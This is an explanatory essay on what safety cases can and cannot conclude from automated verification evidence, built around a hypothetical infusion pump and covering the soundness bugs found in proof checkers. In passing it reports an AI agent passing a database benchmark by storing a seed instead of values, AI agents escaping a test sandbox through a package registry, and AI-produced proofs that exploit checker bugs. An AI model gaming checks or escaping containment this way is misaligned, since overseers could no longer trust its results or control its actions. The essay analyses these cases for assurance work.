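# How safety cases should state the limits of automated verification evidence

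## What is a safety case, and which automated checks does it rely on?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. This definition follows a much-cited one in the British military's Defence Standard 00-56. An *assurance case* is the same thing for any critical property, such as security. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

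Under the older style of regulation, an authority writes down the steps a developer must take and an inspector confirms that the developer took them. Aviation software is still regulated largely this way. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical programs, but the computer scientist John Rushby points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) that it does not explicitly explain why meeting them is enough. In a safety case, the developer must give that explanation. Safety cases have been used for sixty years, but Habli and colleagues, who favour the approach, concede that industries adopt it because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it makes systems safer.

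### The parts of a case

A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false. *Evidence* is what someone observed, measured or analysed, such as a test report or the output of a tool. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the main claim, usually through several layers of smaller claims. An *assumption* is a claim that the argument needs but that is deliberately left unsupported.

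Suppose the makers of an infusion pump, a device that feeds drugs or other fluids into a patient at a controlled rate, want to claim that its controller, the software that drives the pump, does not command an overdose. They reason that an overdose could happen if the software calculated the wrong rate or if a memory error corrupted a correct one. So they make two smaller claims. They support the claim that the calculation is correct with test results, and the claim that memory errors do not occur with an analysis of the code. The argument holds only if there is no other route to an overdose, which is so far an assumption.

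An argument that rules out only calculation and memory errors does not show that an infusion pump will deliver the right dose. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, lists a stuck key among the causes of an incorrect dose value. A stuck key can make the pump deliver ten times what the nurse meant to type, even if the calculation and memory are flawless. Specialists would call the stuck key a *defeater*, a reason why some part of the case may be wrong. The makers can repair the argument by adding the stuck key to the list of causes. They can also argue that the list is complete instead of assuming it, using evidence from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the pump could do harm. The statement "these are all the causes" then becomes a *sideclaim*, a condition that must hold for that step of the argument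 to be sound.

Two notations for drawing such arguments are common. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), developed by the British firm Adelard, is a tree of claims and evidence that emphasizes the written justification for each step. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a similar tree in which claims are called "goals" and drawn as rectangles, and evidence is called "solutions" and drawn as circles. GSN users focus more on the overall shape of the argument. An argument drawn in either notation can still be wrong, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. Rushby adds that both notations leave the exact meaning of some elements undefined, including how they treat assumptions.

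### Who writes it and who decides

The system's developer writes the safety case. Independent assessors and a regulator or certification authority review it as part of deciding whether the system may go into use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, a paper on their own stricter method of building cases, that assessors do not redo the developers' work or rebuild the argument, but may commission their own analyses, which can turn up new evidence.

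The US FDA recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers include a safety case in the premarket notification, or "510(k)", for a new or modified infusion pump. In the notification, the manufacturer must show that the pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale and raises no different questions of safety. FDA staff review the safety case and compare its arguments with reports from pumps already in use. Companies that build the most capable AI models have also started to write safety cases, mostly about whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether the company can control them.

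In all these settings, most of the people who make the decisions did not run the checks. They rely on a description of the results and have few ways of noticing if it is too favorable.

### The automated checks

*Automated verification* means any use of a machine to check a system against a stated requirement. Some of these checks are decades old, and others appeared with large language models.

Testing means running the software on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. The *test oracle* is the part of the set-up that determines whether a test passes, and it can be as simple as a table of expected answers. Coverage measures how much of the program the tests exercised. The most basic measure records which lines ran. A stricter measure used in aviation, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change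 the outcome by itself.

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They look for known kinds of defect, such as a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a reserved block of memory) or the use of a variable that has no value yet. Some tools are designed to catch every defect of a given kind, which leads to false alarms. Others limit the number of warnings and miss some defects as a result.

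In bounded model checking, a tool turns the program and a required property into a logical formula, and a solver searches for an execution that breaks the property. The search has a limit, such as a maximum input length or number of loop iterations. If the solver finds no violation, the property holds for every execution of the modelled program within that limit.

For a machine-checked proof, a person or a program writes a proof that the code satisfies a formal specification (a requirement in mathematical language), and a proof checker confirms each step. Such a proof can cover inputs of every length, but writing it has traditionally taken much more expert labour than the other checks.

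An AI model seldom has a specification precise enough to prove anything against, so evaluators give the model a set of tasks and have software score the answers, which is easiest with multiple-choice questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an automated evaluation as one in which no human directly judges whether individual answers are correct. The paper is advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards agency NIST introduces its draft guidance from January 2026, cautions that such evaluations cannot meet every objective an evaluator may have.

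A second language model often grades answers that have no single correct form, such as essays or plans, using a scoring guide included in its instructions. Evaluators call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to compare the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. It also warns that evaluators who decide to automate grading are tempted to measure whatever a machine can score instead of what they wanted to know.

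### Three results for one pump

The infusion pump will serve as a running example. It is hypothetical, and its developers have three results for the controller:

- 10,000 automated test demands ran without failure, a demand being one request to which the controller must respond correctly.
- A bounded model checker proved that no memory errors occur while the controller handles messages of up to 64 bytes.
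- A static analysis of the code produced a report in which 12 warnings remain unresolved.

None of these sentences refers to patients. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend bringing evidence into a case in two steps, first with a claim about "something measured" and then with a claim about "something useful". The *measured claim* states what the evidence literally is, for example that 10,000 test demands ran without failure. The *useful claim* states what people take that evidence to mean for safety, for example that the controller does not command an overdose. The argument has to justify the large step from the measured claim to the useful one.

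The static analysis report does not yet support a useful claim, because each of its 12 warnings may be a false alarm or a real defect, and nobody knows which until someone investigates. FDA asks for a static analysis of all the software in a pump. The number of warnings provides none of the detail FDA also wants on each anomaly that the manufacturer leaves unresolved: its symptoms, its location in the code, how to fix it, a search for the same mistake elsewhere, an analysis of the other code that interacts with it, and an explanation of why it could not lead to harm.

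### Uncertainty in the world and about it

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) use a coin to distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is in the world, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is about the world. A person who knows that a coin is fair still cannot say how many heads will come up in 100 tosses, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. If the coin comes from somebody else, it may be biased, which adds epistemic uncertainty.

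The pump controller may have a fault that only a rare sequence of key presses triggers. The uncertainty about whether a nurse will enter that sequence next month is aleatoric, while doubts about whether the fault exists and whether the test oracle had the right doses in its table are epistemic. Bloomfield and Rushby give each kind of uncertainty its own branch of the argument in a worked case that rests on a run of failure-free tests. One branch covers how much reliability a run of that length can statistically support, and the other covers doubts about the oracle and about how the testers carried out the tests.

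Many writers on machine learning distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by whether more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely cited introduction, describes epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the total and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part. On that view, a developer facing epistemic uncertainty should collect more data, which for a test suite most obviously means running more tests.

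*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that collecting more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In its construction, a hidden quantity with two equally likely values determines the answer to the question of interest. The uncertainty is not aleatoric, because nothing about the answer is random once the hidden value is known. But the data that the system gathers in ordinary use carry no information about the hidden value, so the uncertainty stays at log 2, or one bit, however much of that data arrives. A single observation from a different source removes it completely. Whether anyone can reduce an uncertainty therefore depends partly on the kind of data they can collect.

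The pump's developers could easily be in this position if they copied the dose limits in the controller and the expected answers in the test oracle from the same document, and that document had a decimal point in the wrong place for one drug. Another million demands would then pass just as the first 10,000 did, while a single check against the drug's label would expose the error. Running more tests of the same kind is often the easiest way to answer a doubting reviewer, but it can't reveal an error that the controller and the oracle share.

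Epistemic uncertainty can also apply to the safety case's top-level claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which applies Bloomfield and Rushby's method to advanced AI, includes uncertainty about whether that claim is the right one to argue for.

### What a machine can check about the argument itself

A machine can also examine at least part of a safety case's argument. *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) divides all doubts about a case into doubts about logic, which concern whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and doubts about epistemology, which concern whether the premises are true. The second kind are doubts about whether the developers have the right requirements, know the environment, and have found the hazards.

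He argued that software could take over most of the work on logic. If developers write the argument in a formal language, a program can check every step, and a reviewer can delete an assumption and see where the proof fails. Judging the premises takes human experience and insight. Tools can help explore a model of the environment, but they cannot determine whether the model matches the real environment. Some steps in the formal argument would therefore have a justification that amounts to "because an expert says so" instead of a proof, with the expert's reasons attached.

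Rushby's example is the ontological argument, a centuries-old attempt to prove by logic alone that God exists. His version passed a proof checker, but hardly anyone will think that settles the question. Most readers will closely examine the premises and how he translated the conclusion into logic. A reviewer should treat a formally verified pump controller the same way.

The record of aviation gives some support to Rushby's view that premises are the harder problem. According to Rushby, all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft up to that time originated in flawed system requirements, or in a mismatch between those and the top-level software requirements. Checking the code against its own requirements would not have caught these faults. He called his proposals speculative, and he expected completeness to be the worst difficulty, because it is easier to justify the hazards on a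 list than to justify the claim that no others exist. In the pump's case, a program can confirm that the claim about overdoses follows if the listed causes are the only ones, but it cannot confirm that the list includes every cause, such as the stuck key.

His "epistemic doubt" is a little narrower than epistemic uncertainty in the sense of the coin example, because it excludes unnoticed holes in the logic. These are also gaps in somebody's knowledge rather than random events, but he treats them separately because a machine can find them.

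Doubts about the premises remain no matter how many good results the tools produce, so some people want to set a ceiling in advance on what a given kind of evidence may support, however good the result. The ceiling applies either to *confidence*, an assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true, or to the reliability figure. Such a ceiling can be called an *epistemic cap*, though this is not a standard term; regulators speak instead of limits on what a developer may claim.

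## What does a passed proof or analysis establish?

The infusion pump's developers have a proof that no memory errors occur while the controller handles messages of up to 64 bytes. Anyone who relies on that proof needs to know what it took for granted. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, offer a compact way to ask. They write the acceptance of a program as

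E(P, R, M) = pass

P is the program and R is the written requirements. M is the *environment model*, the conditions under which the developers assume the program will run. E is the evaluator, which can be a test suite, a static analyser, a proof checker or a human reviewer. In the pump's proof, P is the controller code, R is the absence of memory errors, M includes the 64-byte limit and a description of how the processor behaves, and E is the model checker.

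People want a program that does what they intend in the world where it runs. A program that meets R under M may not do this, because R only approximates their intention and M only approximates that world.

### The three gaps

An *evaluation gap* exists when the evaluator accepts the program even though it breaks a written requirement under conditions that M includes. Testing usually leaves such a gap because no test suite covers every case. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, an AI model's solution counts as correct if it passes the task's tests. According to Krentsel and colleagues, 7.8% of the solutions counted as correct fail the software developers' own tests.

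A *requirement gap* is a difference between the written requirement and what the people responsible want. A *model gap* is a difference between the environment assumed in the check and the one in which the system runs. Krentsel and colleagues illustrate both with an AI agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps each value under a name and returns it on request. The benchmark generated its test values from a seed, a starting number from which a program can recompute the whole sequence. The agent's version stored the seed instead of the values and recomputed them when asked. It passed every correctness test and ran about six times as fast, but it was useless as a database.

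The requirement gap was that nobody had written down the rule that a store must keep the values its clients supply. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought of it either. The model gap was that real clients send unpredictable values. Testing with unpredictable values would have exposed this trick, because the store would have returned the wrong data. But it would not have filled in other missing requirements, such as whether the values must survive a crash.

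A sound proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every execution that M allows. A static analyser that catches every defect of a given kind closes the gap for that kind of defect. But the proof takes R and M as inputs and cannot correct them. For example, a correct proof could have shown that the agent's version returned the right value for every sequence the benchmark could generate.

The pump's stuck key is a similar case. Suppose the developers prove that the controller always delivers the rate it receives from the keypad. When the key sticks, the controller delivers the tenfold rate, as proved. Engineers might call this a requirement gap, because the controller should have questioned an implausible dose, or a model gap, because the developers assumed that the keypad passes on what the nurse types. The two gaps are less distinct in practice than in theory, but either diagnosis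 would lead to a repair.

### Can anyone certify that the outer gaps are closed?

Krentsel and colleagues claim that in an open and changing world, it is generally impossible to certify that there is no requirement gap. Someone would have to show that the requirements R permit exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept. Those people cannot state everything they want in advance, and they discover some of it only by using the system. They also cannot judge every possible behaviour individually. A program trained to predict their judgments might match all the past ones and still get the next one wrong.

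In their argument about the model gap, Krentsel and colleagues say that no reasoning within a model M can establish that M leaves out nothing that matters, because that claim concerns what lies outside M. Adding detail produces a larger model, and the same doubt applies to it. They credit the point to the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who made it about program correctness in the 1980s.

The argument about the model gap is logically hard to fault, but it does limited damage to safety cases. In that argument, "certify" means to establish beyond all doubt, and safety cases don't claim to do that for the physical world. An engineer who has run the pump's processor across its full temperature range has good evidence about M, though not a proof. Krentsel and colleagues also think the realistic aim is to keep narrowing the gaps.

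The argument about the requirement gap is partly true by definition. Krentsel and colleagues define intent as having no authoritative written form, so any written statement of it counts as part of R, and no document can settle whether R matches the intent. A regulator and a manufacturer could agree to treat the signed requirement for some property as the intent. That would settle who is responsible if something goes wrong, but not whether the pump is safe.

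They allow an exception for tightly bounded problems. An 8-bit adder, for example, adds two numbers between 0 and 255. If the only requirement is the correct sum modulo 256 under the fixed rules of Boolean logic, R can state that exactly and M can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs. This closes both gaps, but only for that property. Timing, power consumption, heat tolerance and behaviour under faults would each need additions to R and M, which might have gaps of their own. The exception therefore applies to the adder as a piece of Boolean algebra and does not extend to a physical chip.

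A recent experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives some idea of how much a correct requirement helps. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it was supposed to follow. When the model wrote informal correctness proofs, it found 8 of the bugs if it had to infer the rule from the source code and all 21 if the researchers supplied the rule. Supplying the rule also raised the number found by code review from 11 to 20. However, the researchers could supply exactly the rule that each bug broke because they already knew the bugs, whereas someone writing requirements for a new pump doesn't know which rule will turn out to matter.

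Adding automated reviewers does not solve this if they all work from the same R and M, just as more tests could not reveal a misplaced decimal point shared by the pump's controller and test oracle. Krentsel and colleagues also warn that an AI agent that repeatedly revises its program against a fixed evaluator is in effect searching for the gaps. A pass is therefore weaker evidence if the developer repeatedly used the same check to guide the work.

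### What any proof of safety depends on

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, list four conditions that must hold before a machine-checked proof of safety guarantees anything about a deployed system:

- **The verifier is sound.** The proof checker accepts only valid proofs. This has failed in practice, including in Lean, a widely used proof checker, in 2026.
- **The theory is consistent.** The axioms and rules in which the proof is written do not contradict each other. In a contradictory theory, every statement has a proof.
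- **The definitions are adequate.** The formal statement means what people take it to mean. For software, this is above all the definition of what counts as a violation.
- **The schema is adequate.** Kang and Kim use "schema" for the rules that tie each symbol in the model to something in the real system, such as which channels count as inputs.

The proof depends on all four but does not establish any of them. Krentsel and colleagues assume the first two when they say that a proof closes the evaluation gap. Inadequate definitions amount to a requirement gap, and an inadequate schema amounts to a model gap.

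Some of these conditions deserve more worry than others. Every proof in a given theory assumes that the theory is consistent. That assumption can't be removed entirely, because Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. But logicians have studied it for about a century, and it is a less urgent concern for a pump manufacturer than other conditions are.

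Software can check a formal proof, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement says what was intended. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Lean and Mathlib organisations as certifying that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. Certifying the statement required someone to confirm that it really was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have long agreed on what that hypothesis says, but the specification of a new pump controller has had far fewer readers, and they may not agree on what it should say.

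The schema matters only for things that people deploy. Kang and Kim give the example of an escape in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got out through the package registry, which supplied them with software. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI's tests of the environment treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents found that they could also make it send requests elsewhere. A safety proof that made the same assumption about the registry would have been valid, but it would not have prevented the escape.

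### What undecidability and incompleteness rule out

Some writers go further and argue that safety is mathematically impossible to verify. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Kang and Kim derive a similar result for safety, that under mild conditions no single procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe.

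One input that makes a program misbehave is enough to show that the program is unsafe. Logicians call a claim of this kind, that some case exists, a Σ₁ statement. The claim that a program is safe covers every input and any length of run, which makes it a Π₁ statement, and no finite list of passed tests establishes it. Kang and Kim also prove that a cleverer search does not remove this limit. Any search that stops after a set number of attempts will find nothing wrong with infinitely many unsafe programs, whether a highly capable AI model chooses the attempts or a counter works through them in order.

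Developers can still prove particular programs safe, usually by finding an *invariant*, a property that the program never loses. For the pump, the invariant might be that the commanded rate stays at or below the limit for the drug. The developers would prove that this holds when the pump starts, that no single step of the program can make it false, and that no state in which it holds counts as an overdose. Each of these facts concerns one state or one step, but together they cover a run of any length. The method can't succeed for an unsafe program, and some safe programs have no proof in a given theory. Kang and Kim therefore advise developers to design a system from the start so that they can prove it safe.

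Strictly speaking, Turing's theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. Kang and Kim reply that this does not help the defender in practice, since a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, far too many to visit. They are right about testing, but the pump's developers used a model checker to cover all 2⁵¹² (roughly 10¹⁵⁴) different messages of exactly 64 bytes by reasoning about a formula. Undecidability does not undermine that result. The remaining doubts are about R, M and whether the model checker itself works.

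Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a broader limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so it is high for a long random string and very low for a million zeros. Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system (the input, the output and the policy that the output must obey) as a string x. His theorem applies to any fixed theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For all sufficiently large n, such a theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

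The proof is by contradiction. If the theory could prove, for arbitrarily large n, that some specific x has no description shorter than n bits, a short program could search the theory's proofs for the first such result and print its x. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to specify n. For large n, the program would therefore be a description of x much shorter than n bits, contradicting what the theory proved.

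The theorem is correct, but the difficulty comes entirely from the second half of the statement, which requires proving that x has high complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory cannot prove high complexity beyond some point, whatever the string is about. This does not limit proofs of compliance alone. Hasan nevertheless concludes in a corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity. A counterexample is a policy that a commanded rate must not exceed 100 millilitres per hour. If x contains that rate and a megabyte of random sensor readings, it is highly complex, but a verifier can certify compliance by checking only the rate. Hasan's remedy, to attach a proof of compliance to every output, also conflicts with the corollary, because he defines certification as the existence of such a proof.

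These results show that no single procedure can settle the question for every program, and that a failed search does not prove safety. Developers can still prove specific properties of specific programs. When such a proof provides less assurance than expected, the cause is more likely to be something ordinary than these theoretical limits.

### Bounded model checking in practice

Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined what developers prove with tools like the pump's. They searched public code for projects that use either of two bounded model checkers, CBMC for C and Kani for Rust. From 457 eligible projects they chose 12 per tool, favoring popular, mature and varied ones. The sample includes operating system kernels, cryptographic libraries and a database, and contains 2,005 checks. Each check is built around a *harness*, a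 small program that sets up the inputs, calls the code being checked and states what should be true.

The researchers ran all of the checks, and 1,948 ran to completion, with a median time of 0.62 seconds and no reports of a violated property. Two reported that their loop limits were too low. This near-perfect record is unsurprising because the projects already maintain these checks. The meaning of the passes depended on choices that readers cannot infer from the word "verified".

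Most developers accepted the tool's default list of properties to check. CBMC users enabled 97% of the default checks and 53% of the optional ones. Kani users enabled all of the defaults and none of the options. Only two of the 12 CBMC projects checked for memory leaks, where a program keeps reserving memory and never releases it. The pump's claim of "no memory errors" might therefore not cover leaks, which could matter in a device that runs for days. Most projects also wrote their own requirements, but only half of the CBMC projects checked anywhere that a result was correct for its inputs, which is a stronger requirement than falling within some range.

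Assumptions about the environment were common too:

| Choice | Share of the 2,005 checks |
|---|---|
| Restricts the inputs | 63% |
| Sets an explicit limit on loops | 54% |
| Replaces some function with a simplified stand-in | 31% |

The loop limits were low, with a typical maximum of two iterations, but every project used unwinding assertions, which make the check fail if an allowed input needs more iterations than the limit permits. When these assertions are on, a passed check shows that the limit was high enough for every allowed input. The main concern is then which inputs are allowed, because a harness that admits only two-byte buffers will never need a third iteration. For the pump, a reviewer should ask what prevents a 65-byte message from reaching the controller.

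Coverage was also high within individual checks but low across large projects. The typical check exercised 98% of the lines it could reach. The projects had between 35 and 12,570 functions, but the checks for any one project together touched at most 264. The share was smaller in larger projects, and at most about 2% in the largest.

Most worryingly, Kolyakov and colleagues found mistakes in the properties themselves in 35 harnesses across ten projects, and 34 of the 35 passed. In s2n-tls, a library for encrypted connections, one check was meant to confirm that two bytes, joined together, equal a stored number. C evaluates the comparison before it joins the bytes, so any nonzero upper byte makes the condition true, even if the joined bytes don't equal the number. In x86_64, a Rust library, a condition amounts to "the address is not A, or it is not B". Every address satisfies that, since A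 and B are different. The harness for normal operation kept only the addresses that fail the condition, so it checked no inputs and passed.

Thirty-five errors in 2,005 checks is under 2%, but the true rate could be higher. A language model flagged suspicious cases for one of the researchers to review, and the study doesn't estimate how many errors the model missed. Developers can catch such mistakes with mutation testing, in which they break the program on purpose and see whether the check detects the fault.

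### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Machine-checked proofs avoid some of these limits, and they have become much cheaper to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification firm.

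*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a project that began with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to some part of a library. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and then wrote proofs that the programs meet them. The proofs are too long for anyone to read, but a separate program, the proof checker Rocq, confirmed them. A human reviewer's time is better spent on the statements they prove.

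EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. In the proofs, the programs run on models of a RISC-V processor (an open chip design) and the Linux operating system. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Errors in Software"), adds that the programs are single-threaded (they do one thing at a time) and statically linked (all the code they need is in one file).

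Within those limits, a proof is much stronger evidence than fuzzing, which can try only some of the inputs. One bug that Claude found, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. The proofs are about compiled code, so nobody has to trust that the compiler translated the source correctly.

Suppose the pump reads its list of drugs and dose limits with one of these libraries. Its makers could cite the proof, but they could not infer from it that:

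- the library reads the list correctly, because a program that returns the wrong dose limit without crashing satisfies the proved property;
- functions that the proved entry points never call are safe;
- the library is safe on the pump's own processor, if that is an Arm chip, because the compiled code is different;
- the library is safe when several threads use it at once;
- their copy is the one that Claude proved safe, because in some cases Claude fixed bugs first and proved the repaired version.

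Using a matching RISC-V chip would not remove the need for evidence that the real chip and operating system behave like the models. According to РБК-Украина, Anthropic acknowledges that the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions given in each proof. The work consists of no-crash proofs for 239 entry points, but Smith's headline describes it as "Verify 123 open source libraries", which suggests far more. The difference matters because libraries with verified code have had vulnerabilities before.

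### How seL4 states its assumptions

The best-known model for stating such limits is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof of its *functional correctness*, meaning that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification of the kernel prescribes. This is a far stronger property than not crashing. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the effort at 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C.

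The seL4 project has published a list of what its proof assumes. The main items are these:

- The kernel's assembly code, which handles entry to the kernel and direct access to the hardware, is correct.
- The hardware works as specified, is free of tampering and stays within its operating conditions.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- The code that starts the kernel leaves it in the right initial state.
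- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either switched off or trustworthy.

The 2009 proof also assumed a correct compiler. Later work removed that assumption for some processors by comparing the compiled code with the C source. A separate confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel that could leak information. The project acknowledges that this is false, because programs can learn things from how long an operation takes.

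A list like this marks the *verification boundary*, the line between what a check covered and what people trust without a check. Some newer projects specify this boundary in even more detail. The Ethereum Foundation has a list for its work on SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The trusted items include the official RISC-V specification, the tools that translate code and specification into the proof checker's language, and the theorem statements themselves.

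That last item matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in making this claim, but Kolyakov and colleagues' 34 passing harnesses also support it.

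Publishing a proof's assumptions also helps engineers who build on the verified software. If the pump's makers built their controller on seL4, they could check each assumption against their own device. For the memory assumption, for example, they would look for any component, such as a network chip, that can write to memory by itself. If they found one, they would have to disable it, restrict it or argue in the safety case that it is trustworthy, because the kernel's proof doesn't cover what happens when such a component writes to the wrong place.

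## How far can the checking tool itself be trusted?

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. If a bug lets it accept a proof of one contradiction, every other statement can be proved too. Developers therefore try to minimize the *trusted base*, the parts that must work correctly for the checker's results to be reliable.

### The trusted base of a proof checker

People and AI models mostly write Lean proofs with *tactics*, commands that search for a proof of some step. Every tactic has to write out its result in full in Lean's basic logic, and a small program called the *kernel* then checks that result. According to the official manual, the Lean Language Reference, the kernel does nothing else, so bugs in tactics do not threaten the system as a whole.

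The kernel depends on a compiler to turn its source code into machine code, a *runtime* to manage its memory, and a library to do arithmetic on very large numbers. An error in any of these could make the kernel accept a false proof. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), describe such an error in the runtime, where a counter could overflow and corrupt memory. A researcher at OpenAI found the error with the company's internal models, and it could be used to prove a false statement. Starting with the same release, Lean requires a recent version of the arithmetic library because bugs in older versions could lead to unsound results in rare cases.

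Users who read a verdict on screen also rely on code outside the kernel. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed a nonsensical proof that Lean's editor had marked as checked. The firm traced the problem to a function that cuts pieces out of text, and stressed that the kernel's logic was not at fault.

The bounded model checker that the pump's developers used has a larger trusted base than Lean, because that base includes the step that translates the program into a formula. Many solvers can produce a proof of their answer for a small separate program to check. That check does not cover the translation, so if the translation is wrong, the solver's answer can be correct for the formula even though the formula describes a different program.

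### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of Nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

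The Lean developers later published a postmortem, which skybrian excerpted at length on the discussion site Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had failed to check one component of a certain kind of definition, so an ill-formed expression could go undetected there. Lean's front end normally catches such expressions, so the false proof had to bypass it. Nanoda did check that component but was missing an unrelated check. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs at once by placing in the component that Lean's kernel didn't check an expression that the old Nanoda accepted.

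On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and released corrected versions the same day. Nanoda's maintainers had fixed their bug the week before, after a report from someone else. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen that report.

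The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advised anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update Nanoda as well as Lean, and promised investment in more tests and more independent checkers. Two weeks later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed twelve kernel fixes and precautions, including the Collatz fix. Two of them closed holes that, unless the user also ran an external checker, could have let invalid proofs past even comparator, the tool the developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources.

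Patrick Hulin had found another such bug that summer with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records. OpenAI's models found three more by September, counting the runtime error. Lean is not unusually fragile. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

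### Two checkers against accident and against search

The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives a common argument for using several checkers: a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument when errors are accidental. If two checkers each have one bug, in different places, a mathematician's honest mistake will get past both only if it happens to touch both bugs, which is extremely unlikely.

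Agreement between two separately written checkers is strong evidence against accidental error, because both would have to wrongly accept the same proof by coincidence. It is weaker evidence when an optimising system has had the chance to look for weaknesses the checkers share, because the system may find an invalid proof that both accept, if one exists.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes a similar distinction between honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are written to exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This makes sense even if the AI model intends no harm, because repeated attempts against the same checker amount to a search for its bugs. By this standard, the proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries should also be checked as strictly as malicious ones,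 although Rocq, rather than Lean, confirmed them.

"Separately written" checkers can also be less independent than the label suggests. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 besides the official one and proved parts of it correct. Yet in July 2026 Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because its handling of the relevant definitions was ported from the official code. In September, one of the false proofs from OpenAI's tests got past both the official kernel and Nanoda. The developers believed Lean4Lean did not have that bug, so a different checker helped in each case.

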